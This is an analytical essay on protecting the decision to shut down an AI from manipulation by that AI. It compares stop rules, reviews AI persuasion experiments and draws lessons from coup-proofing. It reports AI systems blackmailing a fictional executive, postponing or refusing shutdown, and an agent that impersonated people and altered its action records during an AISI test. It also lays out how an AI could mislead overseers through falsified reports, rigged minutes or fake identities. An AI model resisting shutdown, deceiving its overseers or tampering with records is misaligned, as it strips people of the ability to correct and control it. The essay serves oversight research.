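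A ratio of 3,150 is not unreasonable if a missed stop could be a catastrophe and a false one interrupts service for a few days. With p at 0.7, letting any one of the five order a stop becomes the best rule once a missed stop is 56 times as harmful as a false one. A more persuasive AI should therefore require fewer people to agree before it is stopped.

This calculation unrealistically keeps each person's error rates fixed when the rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz argue in the 1985 version that reviewers in a polyarchy demand stronger evidence, because nobody will check their approval and other reviewers have already rejected some of the projects they see. A holder who can shut down an AI alone would probably hesitate more than one who needs two others to agree. The any-one rule would then produce fewer false stops and more missed stops than the table shows.

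### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) names the problem of false stops under the any-one rule. When several people who care only about the common good can each take an action, and they judge it independently, whoever overestimates its value the most will take it, even if everyone else thinks it a mistake. If the action is harmful, and the harm equals one standard deviation of the error in people's judgments, the chance that at least one of four people takes it is about one half.

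The curse also works in reverse. If an action needs everyone's consent, whoever underestimates its value the most can block it, as any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a version of the same problem. A rule that all holders must agree to a shutdown is therefore also subject to the curse, which in this case prevents shutdowns that are needed.

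The proposed remedy is for people in this position to become less willing to act or block alone, until the bias disappears. They could discuss the matter, defer to the group, or set a higher threshold for acting on their own judgement. In one example, a person should act alone only if the benefit appears to exceed 0.54 standard deviations when two people are free to act, or 1 standard deviation when four are.

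This is sensible advice when the others' restraint reflects their honest judgement, but it is more dangerous when an AI may have influenced them. A misaligned AI could reasonably argue to each holder that four well-informed colleagues have seen the same system and left it on, so a lone shutdown is probably a mistake. But if the AI has captured those colleagues, their restraint is almost no evidence of whether the system is safe. The curse assumes that the holders' errors are random, whereas an AI that manipulates them would choose which errors they make.

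There are other reasons not to apply the remedy too strictly to shutdown. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse is milder for actions that people can undo, and a company can usually restart a system it stopped by mistake. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, notes that they also concede that the historical record does not clearly support the principle.

### When one influence reaches everyone

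All of this arithmetic has assumed that the AI captures holders independently. That is its least realistic assumption. A common cause is one influence that misleads several holders at once, such as a falsified report that they all read. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common cause misleads everyone, and otherwise p is 0.2 as before. The chance of a missed stop is then 0.1 plus 0.9 times the earlier figure:

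- **One holder:** 28%
- **Any one of five:** 10%
- **Three of five:** 15%
- **All five:** 71%

Letting any one of five holders stop the system is still the best of these rules, but it now misses slightly more than a third as many stops as a single holder would, up from about one six-hundredth. Adding more holders barely helps. If any one of a hundred people could stop the system, the chance of a missed stop would still be 10%. Halving the chance of a common cause would reduce it to 5%.

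Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why adding jurors eventually stops helping. Condorcet's theorem treats each juror's vote as a separate signal of the truth. Real jurors see only the evidence presented in court, and it can mislead all of them, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If ten jurors wrongly vote to acquit a guilty defendant, the eleventh is therefore likely to do the same. More jurors can correct one another's misreadings of the evidence, but they can't correct for evidence that is itself misleading. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

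Suppose the evidence about an AI is misleading 10% of the time, and each holder reads it correctly 80% of the time. A majority of five then misses 15% of necessary shutdowns and a majority of eleven misses 11%, with the rate approaching 10% as the group grows. If any one of five can order a shutdown alone, the group misses only 3.3%, because a holder sometimes misreads misleading evidence and orders a necessary shutdown by accident. A real group might get the same benefit from a stubborn member who distrusts the report for no good reason, though that person would also cause unnecessary shutdowns.

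Dietrich and List also show that even a unanimous and arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt if the evidence is too weak. A misaligned AI could exploit this by keeping the evidence against it weak, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Enlarging the Oversight Committee would not have helped if it insisted on proof.

Correlation can work against the AI. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, both judgements are wrong 4% of the time and at least one is wrong 36% of the time. If the errors always coincide, both figures become 20%. Correlation therefore increases failures when one correct judgement is enough, and reduces them when every judgement has to be correct. This makes independence most valuable under the any-one rule. For five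 holders with p at 0.2, fully shared capture would raise missed stops under that rule from 0.03% to 20%, but reduce them under unanimity from 67% to 20%.

### Shared advisers

If five officials with shutdown authority ask the same AI model to assess a warning, a single mistake or lie can reach all of them. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. When they traded in a simulated market, they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent working alone.

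Giving each official a different model helps less than expected because different models often make the same errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they always erred together, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

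Newer models make fewer errors, but they share many of those that remain. Beaumaster and Schrater asked models to infer what teammates in cooperative tasks were likely to do. The error rate fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for the far stronger Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that three observers would all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. In general, according to *Odds Law* (2026), n voters whose votes have correlation γ are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

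Taking a majority vote among models may discard useful warnings. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models, and their majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If one adviser's warning were enough to trigger a stop, the group would act on a lone correct warning, but it would also act on many false ones.

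*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on what one compares it with, since models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Different advisers may help if the models share a blind spot, but not if the evidence is too difficult for any of them. The chance of a missed stop is high in either case.

People may also resist their advisers' errors. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found no detectable shift towards the models' errors. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Novices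 who had AI help during training became more accurate, but they shared more errors than those who had help only while making diagnoses. In the second experiment, earlier help with diagnoses reduced shared errors once the novices worked alone. So a shared AI adviser can make people's judgements more alike, but does not always do so.

These experiments mostly measure honest mistakes. A misaligned adviser could give good advice on everything except its own shutdown, and mislead everyone with shutdown authority on that one question. Its error rate on other questions would then be a poor measure of the danger. An adviser from another company would still be useful, because even if it had the same blind spots, it might not have the same reason to lie. It would be much less useful if both advisers relied on the same falsified logs.

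### Parallel campaigns

A human lobbyist who has to persuade five people instead of one has less time for each, and so should be less likely to persuade any one of them. An AI that can run many copies of itself might not have this limit. It could study all five holders of shutdown authority at once and approach each separately with a different argument.

Separate campaigns by the same AI would still have correlated results, because they would all depend on how persuasive that AI is. Suppose the chance of capturing each holder, p, is equally likely to be 0.2 for all five or 0.7 for all five. If p were fixed at the average, 0.45, the AI would capture all five independently only 1.8% of the time. But the chance is 0.03% if p is 0.2 and 17% if p is 0.7, which averages to 8.4%. Uncertainty about the AI's skill therefore makes the any-one rule less safe than the average p suggests.

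The AI could also send the holders messages that support one another. A holder who checked a claim with a colleague might hear it confirmed, without knowing that the colleague's information came from the same system. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. The AI could also link the holders' decisions by making offers that depend on how the others vote.

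Approaching holders separately carries a risk for the AI, because each one might notice the manipulation. Under the any-one rule, a holder who noticed could stop the system at once, and under any other rule that person could still warn the rest. A falsified report that everyone reads is safer for the AI in this respect, because all the holders see the same thing and comparing what they received would not expose it.

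## Can present AI systems influence people who hold such power?

Present AI systems can change what ordinary people think in a short text conversation, and in recent experiments they did so better than skilled human persuaders. There is little evidence about people with real authority. None of the persuasion experiments below tested legislators, officials, executives or security professionals, and none was about switching off an AI. The comparison of stop rules assumed a chance of capturing someone who holds shutdown authority, and that chance is still a guess. But the experiments show which parts of the task AI systems can already manage. In a July 2026 test, AI agents put pressure on a real person whose approval they needed.

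### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of human and AI persuaders. It reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 online survey participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or an AI, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

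The AI beat every group of human persuaders, including experienced debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

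| Persuaders | Shift in ratings compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

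The volume of information seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. Groups of persuaders who made more checkable factual claims per conversation persuaded people more, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' judgments of whether their partner had lied were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a large experiment published in *Science* in 2025, had similarly found that the best way to make a model persuasive was to tell it to supply information. A defence of an AI system might therefore persuade an official partly because it is long and detailed, even if some of the details are false.

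In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. Such fading would matter a good deal in an election campaign but less in a shutdown decision, which might take only hours or days.

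### From opinions to actions

An AI may change an official's opinion without changing what the official does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, that measured whether people acted. An AI talked to each participant for about seven minutes, either about one of eight real petitions or about something neutral. Participants could then sign the petition on a separate website with their name and email address. Talking about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

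The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had.

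If officials respond similarly, the AI would have the most success with those who already dislike the idea of a shutdown. There may be many of them, given the losses a shutdown can cause. An official who was ready to order one would be harder to stop, because a better opinion of the system might not change that official's decision.

However, both petition experiments measured whether an AI could get people to act. If a system runs by default, the AI would only have to get whoever can shut it down to delay. That is probably easier, but none of these experiments measured it.

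*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an older experiment in which a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The experiment had 5,267 participants and covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The pooled difference was a thousandth of a percentage point. But the chatbot typically wrote 281 words in an entire conversation, fewer than the AI that beat the debaters wrote in an average reply. If writing more makes an AI more persuasive, the chatbot may have written too little to outperform the videos.

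### One official and an average

An average shift of about 13 points does not show how often an official would change a decision. Suppose an official rates the case for a shutdown from 0 to 100 and orders one at anything above 50. Lowering the rating by 13 points prevents the shutdown only if the official starts between 50 and 63. Real shifts also vary, so some officials would move much further and many would hardly move.

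Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. This is the figure closest to a changed decision, and the difference is large, but survey respondents face no consequences for changing their minds about a policy. A cabinet secretary, by contrast, could be responsible for a disaster if they left a dangerous system running, or lose their job if they stopped a safe one.

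Officials may be harder to persuade than survey participants, partly because they may know more about the subject, although the experiments suggest that knowledge helps only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Officials also have colleagues they trust, whereas the debaters and canvassers were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows.

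An official would also know that the AI had something to gain. Earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, but the AI in those messages was not arguing for its own survival. People usually discount what someone says when that person has a stake in the outcome, and they may well discount the AI's arguments too. That discount would disappear if the official heard the argument from a colleague who had got it from the AI.

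Other differences make the official more vulnerable than the participants. Most of the experiments were single conversations in which participants had no urgent decision to make. An AI assistant could talk to an official every day for months and learn which arguments worked. The experiments also ended in May 2026, so they do not cover the newest models.

### Threats against a fictional executive

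Persuasion experiments show what an AI can do when told to persuade. In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would pressure people without being told to. They gave the model access to a fictional company's email, and it learned that an executive planned to replace it, along with a damaging secret about that executive. The leading models chose blackmail in 79 to 96% of runs.

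The scenario was highly artificial. The researchers gave the model a secret to exploit and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. The study measured whether a model would make a threat, but because there was no real executive, it could not measure whether anyone would give in.

A small retest had a very different result. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario from the same study, for a total of 48 runs, and no model took the harmful action. Some answers in the blackmail scenario reached the length limit before the model had finished refusing, but in every case the reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail.

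This is encouraging, but 48 runs are not many. If half of them used the blackmail scenario, models that resorted to blackmail 12% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of never doing so in those 24 runs. The scenario had also been public since 2025, so developers could have trained their models to refuse it, or the models could have recognised it. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios.

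Blackmail is also rare in tests that do not steer the model towards it. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed 21 AI agents in ordinary workplace scenarios where nobody asked for anything harmful and a harmless solution was available. Another model judged their actions. Blackmail was the rarest kind of misconduct, at 0.3%. In scenarios that tested for deception, the agents deceived someone 37% of the time.

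The deception figure is more worrying for a holder of shutdown authority, because a false report is harder to notice than a threat.

In the same work, when a scenario gave agents a reason to resist shutdown or restrictions, they did something risky 15.8% of the time. The risky act could be a lie or a leak of private data, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents refused to stop. The average across all motives was higher (20.9%), and agents behaved worst when a shortcut would save them effort. An AI that misleads people to save effort is still misaligned, but it has no particular reason to mislead the person who can switch it off.

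### Do the agents stop when told?

Direct tests of shutdown give lower figures for most models. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) sent seven models a total of 63,000 requests to stop partway through programming work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Overall, they failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not exceed 0.3% on any set, while Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights are public, reached 11.7% on one.

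Some of the non-compliance came from doubt about who was asking. When the researchers removed the signature check, Fable 5's non-compliance rate on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23%. This caution is useful because anyone who can get text in front of an agent can tell it to stop. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one.

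These tests provide little evidence about influence on people, because most of the agents that failed to stop on the benchmark tasks simply kept working. But in tests built from recordings of real programming sessions, 70.5% of the non-compliant responses formally postponed or refused the shutdown. In one test, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but still postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

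In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses in Biyani and colleagues' sessions, the agent accepted the request to stop but used the command for postponing it. Asking for a little more time, with a plausible reason, is about the mildest pressure an AI could put on someone with shutdown authority, and it may be among the most effective. But Biyani and colleagues recorded only the agents' replies, so nobody knows how many operators would have agreed to wait.

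A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Outside judges found the tests from real programming sessions much harder to recognise as tests than those from standard benchmarks, which is a good reason to use more of them. It is less clear which way recognition would distort the results, because a model might behave well if it suspects that someone is watching, or badly if it thinks nobody can get hurt.

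Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, either that its situation was real or that it was a simulation. The model took a risky action in 85 of 400 scenarios when told they were real and in 75 when told they were simulated. The researchers treat this as a meaningful effect of the framing, but a difference of ten scenarios could be due to chance. The experiment also did not examine how a model behaves when it works out for itself that it is in a test.

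### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and posed as several people to pressure the maintainer, who had to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent altered the record of its actions to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

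Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The other two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's rate is a poor guide to how often it would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the activity belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. AISI notes that the mistake is not the full explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI cannot say how far the agents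 understood that they were dealing with real people.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that an AI agent will try to manipulate a real person who stands in its way, without being told to. By contrast, the agents in the Hugging Face breach the same month mainly targeted a company's computers. The agent in AISI's test was trying to complete its exercise and was not facing shutdown. But an agent that will deceive a maintainer to finish a task might also deceive an official whose decision would prevent it from finishing.

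The maintainer's success is weaker evidence that officials would resist. New code stays out of a project until a maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer could protect the project by refusing, ignoring the messages or delaying. If a system runs by default, an official who ignores messages or delays leaves it running. The maintainer could also examine the code, while an official may have only reports to go on. This was one person on one occasion, and AISI says that in several of the cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

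The false identities could be a particular problem for an official who holds shutdown authority alone. A sensible official who distrusted the AI would ask other people for their views, and might hear from the same AI under several names.

### Relying on an assistant every day

An official who uses an AI assistant daily may never argue with it. The risk is then automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In the lung-cancer experiments, AI help sometimes made medical novices' errors more alike. Cabinet secretaries work in a different field, but most are novices at judging whether an AI system is misaligned. They would have to rely on someone else's analysis, and an AI may have done much of it.

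Work by Chen and colleagues suggests that asking an AI system what it would do may produce too reassuring an answer. They gave GPT-4.1 short descriptions of situations and asked whether a risky action was ethical, and it approved in only 3.25% of cases. When it had to choose between the risky action and a harmless one, it chose the risky one 13.5% of the time. The rate was 20% when it acted as an agent in full versions of the scenarios, with tools to use and messages to read. An official who interviewed the model about its principles would have expected it to behave much better than it did.

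Automated monitoring can also mislead officials. The same researchers passed the records of 400 GPT-4.1 runs to Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter. Their judging model had found risky actions in 80 of them. The filter flagged six runs, only one of which was among the 80. An official who relied on the filter alone would have seen six warnings, five of them probably false, and missed the other 79 cases. The judging model also makes mistakes, although it agreed with human reviewers about risky actions in 95% of a small sample. A monitor built to watch agents should do better than a general filter, but an official could not tell a good monitor from a bad one by the number of warnings.

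Misleading evidence of this kind probably matters more than one-to-one persuasion while AI systems are only moderately capable, because it arises without the AI planning it. A misaligned system could deliberately make the evidence more misleading.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments had a person with real authority decide whether to stop an AI system while an AI argued for keeping it on, and none measured how long an AI could delay such a decision. They also did not compare a lone decision-maker with a group under different stop rules, so there is no direct evidence for the central claim that concentrated authority is easier to capture.

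Researchers could test part of this fairly easily by running crisis exercises with serving officials and executives, in which the system should be stopped in some cases and not in others. Some participants would have an AI adviser with secret instructions to protect the system, and others an honest one. Comparing the two groups' missed stops, false stops and hours lost would give a first estimate of how often such an adviser manipulates a holder of shutdown authority. Including several holders in each exercise would also show how often the same adviser misleads them together, which affects how safe it is to let any one of them act.

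Such exercises would still have two major limitations. Officials would know that nobody will die, so they may stop a system more readily than they would in a real crisis. Because the researchers would have told the adviser to protect the system, the results would show how well it can influence officials, but not whether it would try to without being told. Testing that would mean letting an AI that might be misaligned try to influence a real official's decision, which no responsible researcher would do. AISI only learned that an agent would try to manipulate a maintainer because a test had gone wrong.

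## What does coup-proofing teach about dividing the power to act?

No experiment has compared one holder of shutdown authority with several, but rulers have long experience of dividing military power. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) defines coup-proofing as the actions a government takes to prevent a military coup. In a coup, a small group inside the state takes control of a critical part of it and uses that part to displace the rest. Similarly, if only one official could shut down a misaligned AI, the AI would need to manipulate only that official to avoid shutdown. Rulers arranged their armed forces so that no small group could seize power. Some of their methods would help protect a shutdown decision from manipulation, but others would make shutdown harder.

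### How rulers do it

Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Yet Hafez al-Asad, who took over Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still in power when Quinlivan wrote, despite losing wars. He found that they and the Saudi royal family relied on the same five methods:

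- **Loyal appointments:** relatives and members of the ruler's tribe or sect fill the posts that matter most in a coup, while other groups share in the wider government.
- **A parallel military:** a second army answers to the ruler through its own chain of command. It only has to be strong enough to fight disloyal troops near the capital.
- **Overlapping security agencies:** several agencies watch the army and one another, and each reports to the ruler separately.
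- **Technical training:** regular officers learn to judge what a military operation requires, including a coup.
- **Money:** the government pays for all this and gives favoured groups a reason to keep the ruler in place.

According to Quinlivan, better training prevents coups because a skilled officer who sees a parallel army near the palace will want several times its strength before moving against it. The officer then has to recruit more units, and every extra conversation is another chance for the security agencies to discover the plot.

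Iraq shows how these methods developed. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the security chief of the ruling Baath Party, nearly overthrew its leaders. He had planned badly and had little political support, but he came close because he was the country's only security chief. Iraq's security agencies then multiplied. One, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 people, enough to place agents in every formation and at every level of the army.

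Saddam also used party files on members' tribal ties to put people he trusted in key positions, but there were few such people. His own tribe made up about 0.1% of the population, and Quinlivan calculates that a community would need more than 70,000 people to fill a single division, even if every man between 20 and 39 served.

This limit mattered as the Republican Guard, Iraq's main parallel force, grew. When the war with Iran began in 1980, the Guard was little more than one brigade, with many members from Saddam's home town of Tikrit. When the army failed to take the Iranian city of Khorramshahr, the government sent in the Guard but returned one unit to Baghdad to protect the leadership. The Guard had about seven brigades by 1986 and later expanded to 28. Saddam's inner circle was far too small to fill them, so the Guard took in college students and capable soldiers from the regular army.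 After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect the government from the original Guard.

Kzar's attempt is the closest parallel in this history to the shutdown problem, because he controlled the agency that should have caught him. If a single team supplies all the evidence about an AI system, whoever corrupts that team has a similar advantage, and the team may not know it has been corrupted.

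### Do rival forces work?

Quinlivan studied three governments that had survived, so it is hard to know whether they survived because of coup-proofing. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) raises this problem with many earlier studies. She studies counterbalancing, which means offsetting the army with presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside its command. She used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. The dataset records who supervised and staffed each force, how it was equipped and where it was stationed.

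*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combines these data with sixteen case studies and finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. But counterbalancing does not reduce the number of attempts, and an attempt is more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force.

Rival forces could defeat a coup in two ways. Their commanders rarely meet, so plotters may struggle to agree on a plan without attracting attention. Members of a rival force also have a reason to fight, because a new government might disband them and the plotters cannot convincingly promise not to. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, twelve of the sixteen coups failed. The threat of resistance explained the outcomes much better than the difficulty of coordinating.

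The comparison with coup-proofing favours giving shutdown authority to several officials, provided that each has their own reason to use it and can do so alone. One force that fights may be enough to defeat a coup. Similarly, if any official can order a shutdown, it is enough for one of them to resist capture. A second official who takes orders from the first would add little.

The increase in attempts after a ruler creates a new force is harder to interpret. De Bruin argues that soldiers resent the new rival. Her data suggest that the type of force matters, since new militias and intelligence services raise the risk of an attempt the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant relationship with it. But De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out that rulers are more likely to create a new force when they already expect a coup.

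An AI could have a similar incentive without resenting the new holder. If it expected a second official to gain shutdown authority next month, it might try to secure its position before then. This is only a hypothesis, but it suggests governments should be especially careful while changing who has the authority.

De Bruin also finds that coup attempts are more likely to become civil wars when a ruler has an armed counterweight. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that led to civil war. Holders of shutdown authority could have a milder conflict, in which one stops the system and another immediately restarts it. Letting any one of five holders order a shutdown would then achieve very little.

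Other researchers have reached different conclusions about counterbalancing. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, describes a 2012 study by Jonathan Powell in which the number of ground forces had no significant effect on coups, but paramilitary forces reduced both attempts and successes. In Jin's account, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found that coups become less likely as a country approaches two equally strong military organisations, then more likely again beyond that point. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer but leaves the general risk of a coup high.

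The evidence that rival forces help defeat coups is therefore stronger than the evidence that they deter attempts. An AI may be even harder to deter. Coup plotters who fail can expect prison or death, while an AI that fails to persuade the holder of shutdown authority may be free to try another argument, unless the holder recognises the manipulation and shuts it down.

### What it costs in war

Coup-proofing can make an army worse at fighting. Just before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to brigades that led its offensive across the Suez Canal. As Quinlivan recounts, Syria gave them to Asad's guards and to two armoured divisions that it held back, so the three divisions that began the attack lacked the best tanks. Syria eventually used nearly all its T-62s, but in desperate attempts to break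 through after it had lost the element of surprise.

Divided command also keeps people from knowing what their own side is doing. Iraq's chief of staff said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. These are only a few cases, but De Bruin writes that scholars including Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army*, have shown more generally that coup-proofing can undermine armies on the battlefield.

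The drawback of coup-proofing most relevant to shutdown is delay. In late 1983 Asad fell ill and began to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded the largest force in Damascus, wanted to succeed him. On 26 February 1984 units loyal to Asad deployed in the capital. Rifaat moved his own troops in on 30 March, and the confrontation ended only when the brothers met and Rifaat accepted Asad's authority. The deadlock of nearly five weeks was a success for Asad because it prevented a quick seizure of power. But if the holders of shutdown authority were deadlocked for as long, a misaligned AI that runs by default would keep operating the whole time.

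### Joining the winning side

An officer who hears that a coup has begun often cannot tell whether it will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. The book it reviews, *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, treats coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Singh draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He rejects the views that coups are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, which the more popular side wins.

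Singh argues that which side seems certain to win matters more. Plotters try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". Australian Outlook describes this as bluffing. If enough officers believe the claim, they join and make it true. Coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, which fits the theory because other officers are probably more willing to believe that a general has support.

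An AI could use the same weakness against a group that must agree to a shutdown. Suppose three of a company's five directors must vote for one, and all five privately want it. Each director values proposing a shutdown that passes at 1 and staying silent at 0. Proposing one that fails costs 3, because that director loses influence and perhaps a job. If q is the chance that enough colleagues would agree, proposing a shutdown is worthwhile only when

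q × 1 − (1 − q) × 3 > 0

which means that q must be above 75%. If the AI leads each director to believe that the chance is only 60%, none of them will propose the shutdown that all five want. It does not have to change anyone's opinion of whether the system is dangerous.

This works best while the evidence is ambiguous. A director who feared a catastrophe might value a successful shutdown at 30 instead of 1, and would then propose a shutdown if its chance of success were above about 9%.

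The AI could influence what directors expect of one another by ordinary means. If it wrote the minutes and summarised their messages, it could leave out one director's alarm or make another's routine question sound like an objection. It could also invent support for itself, as the agent in AISI's test did when it posed as several people. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh relies on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that the others know. Five directors could all find a report alarming without having common knowledge that they did. They would gain it if each said so in an open discussion, so the AI would benefit from preventing or delaying that discussion.

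The AI's task is easier than the plotters' in one respect, because it only has to make holders expect that nobody will act, which they may well assume already, while plotters have to make officers expect a sudden change of government. But five directors can coordinate more easily than officers can, because they can telephone one another and don't risk execution for guessing wrong. Coordination would probably be harder if the holders worked for different agencies or companies and hardly knew one another.

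If any one holder can order a shutdown, nobody needs to predict how the others will vote. But a holder might still hesitate if they expected the others to reverse the order and blame them for it.

### The guardianship dilemma

The Special Republican Guard existed partly because the ordinary Guard had become strong enough to be a threat. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) describes the general problem that armed forces strong enough to protect a state can also overthrow its government. The Journal of Democracy reports that an elite unit in Benin attempted a coup and took senior generals hostage after failing to seize the president.

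Shutdown authority has a similar problem, because an official who can quickly stop any AI system could also stop one for political reasons or to help a rival company. Restricting the authority reduces that danger but may prevent the official from acting in a serious emergency, as the AI Kill Switch Act might by excluding incidents during testing. The dilemma also applies to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. A monitor capable enough to catch a sophisticated misaligned AI might also be able to deceive the people who rely on it, so they would need a way to check it.

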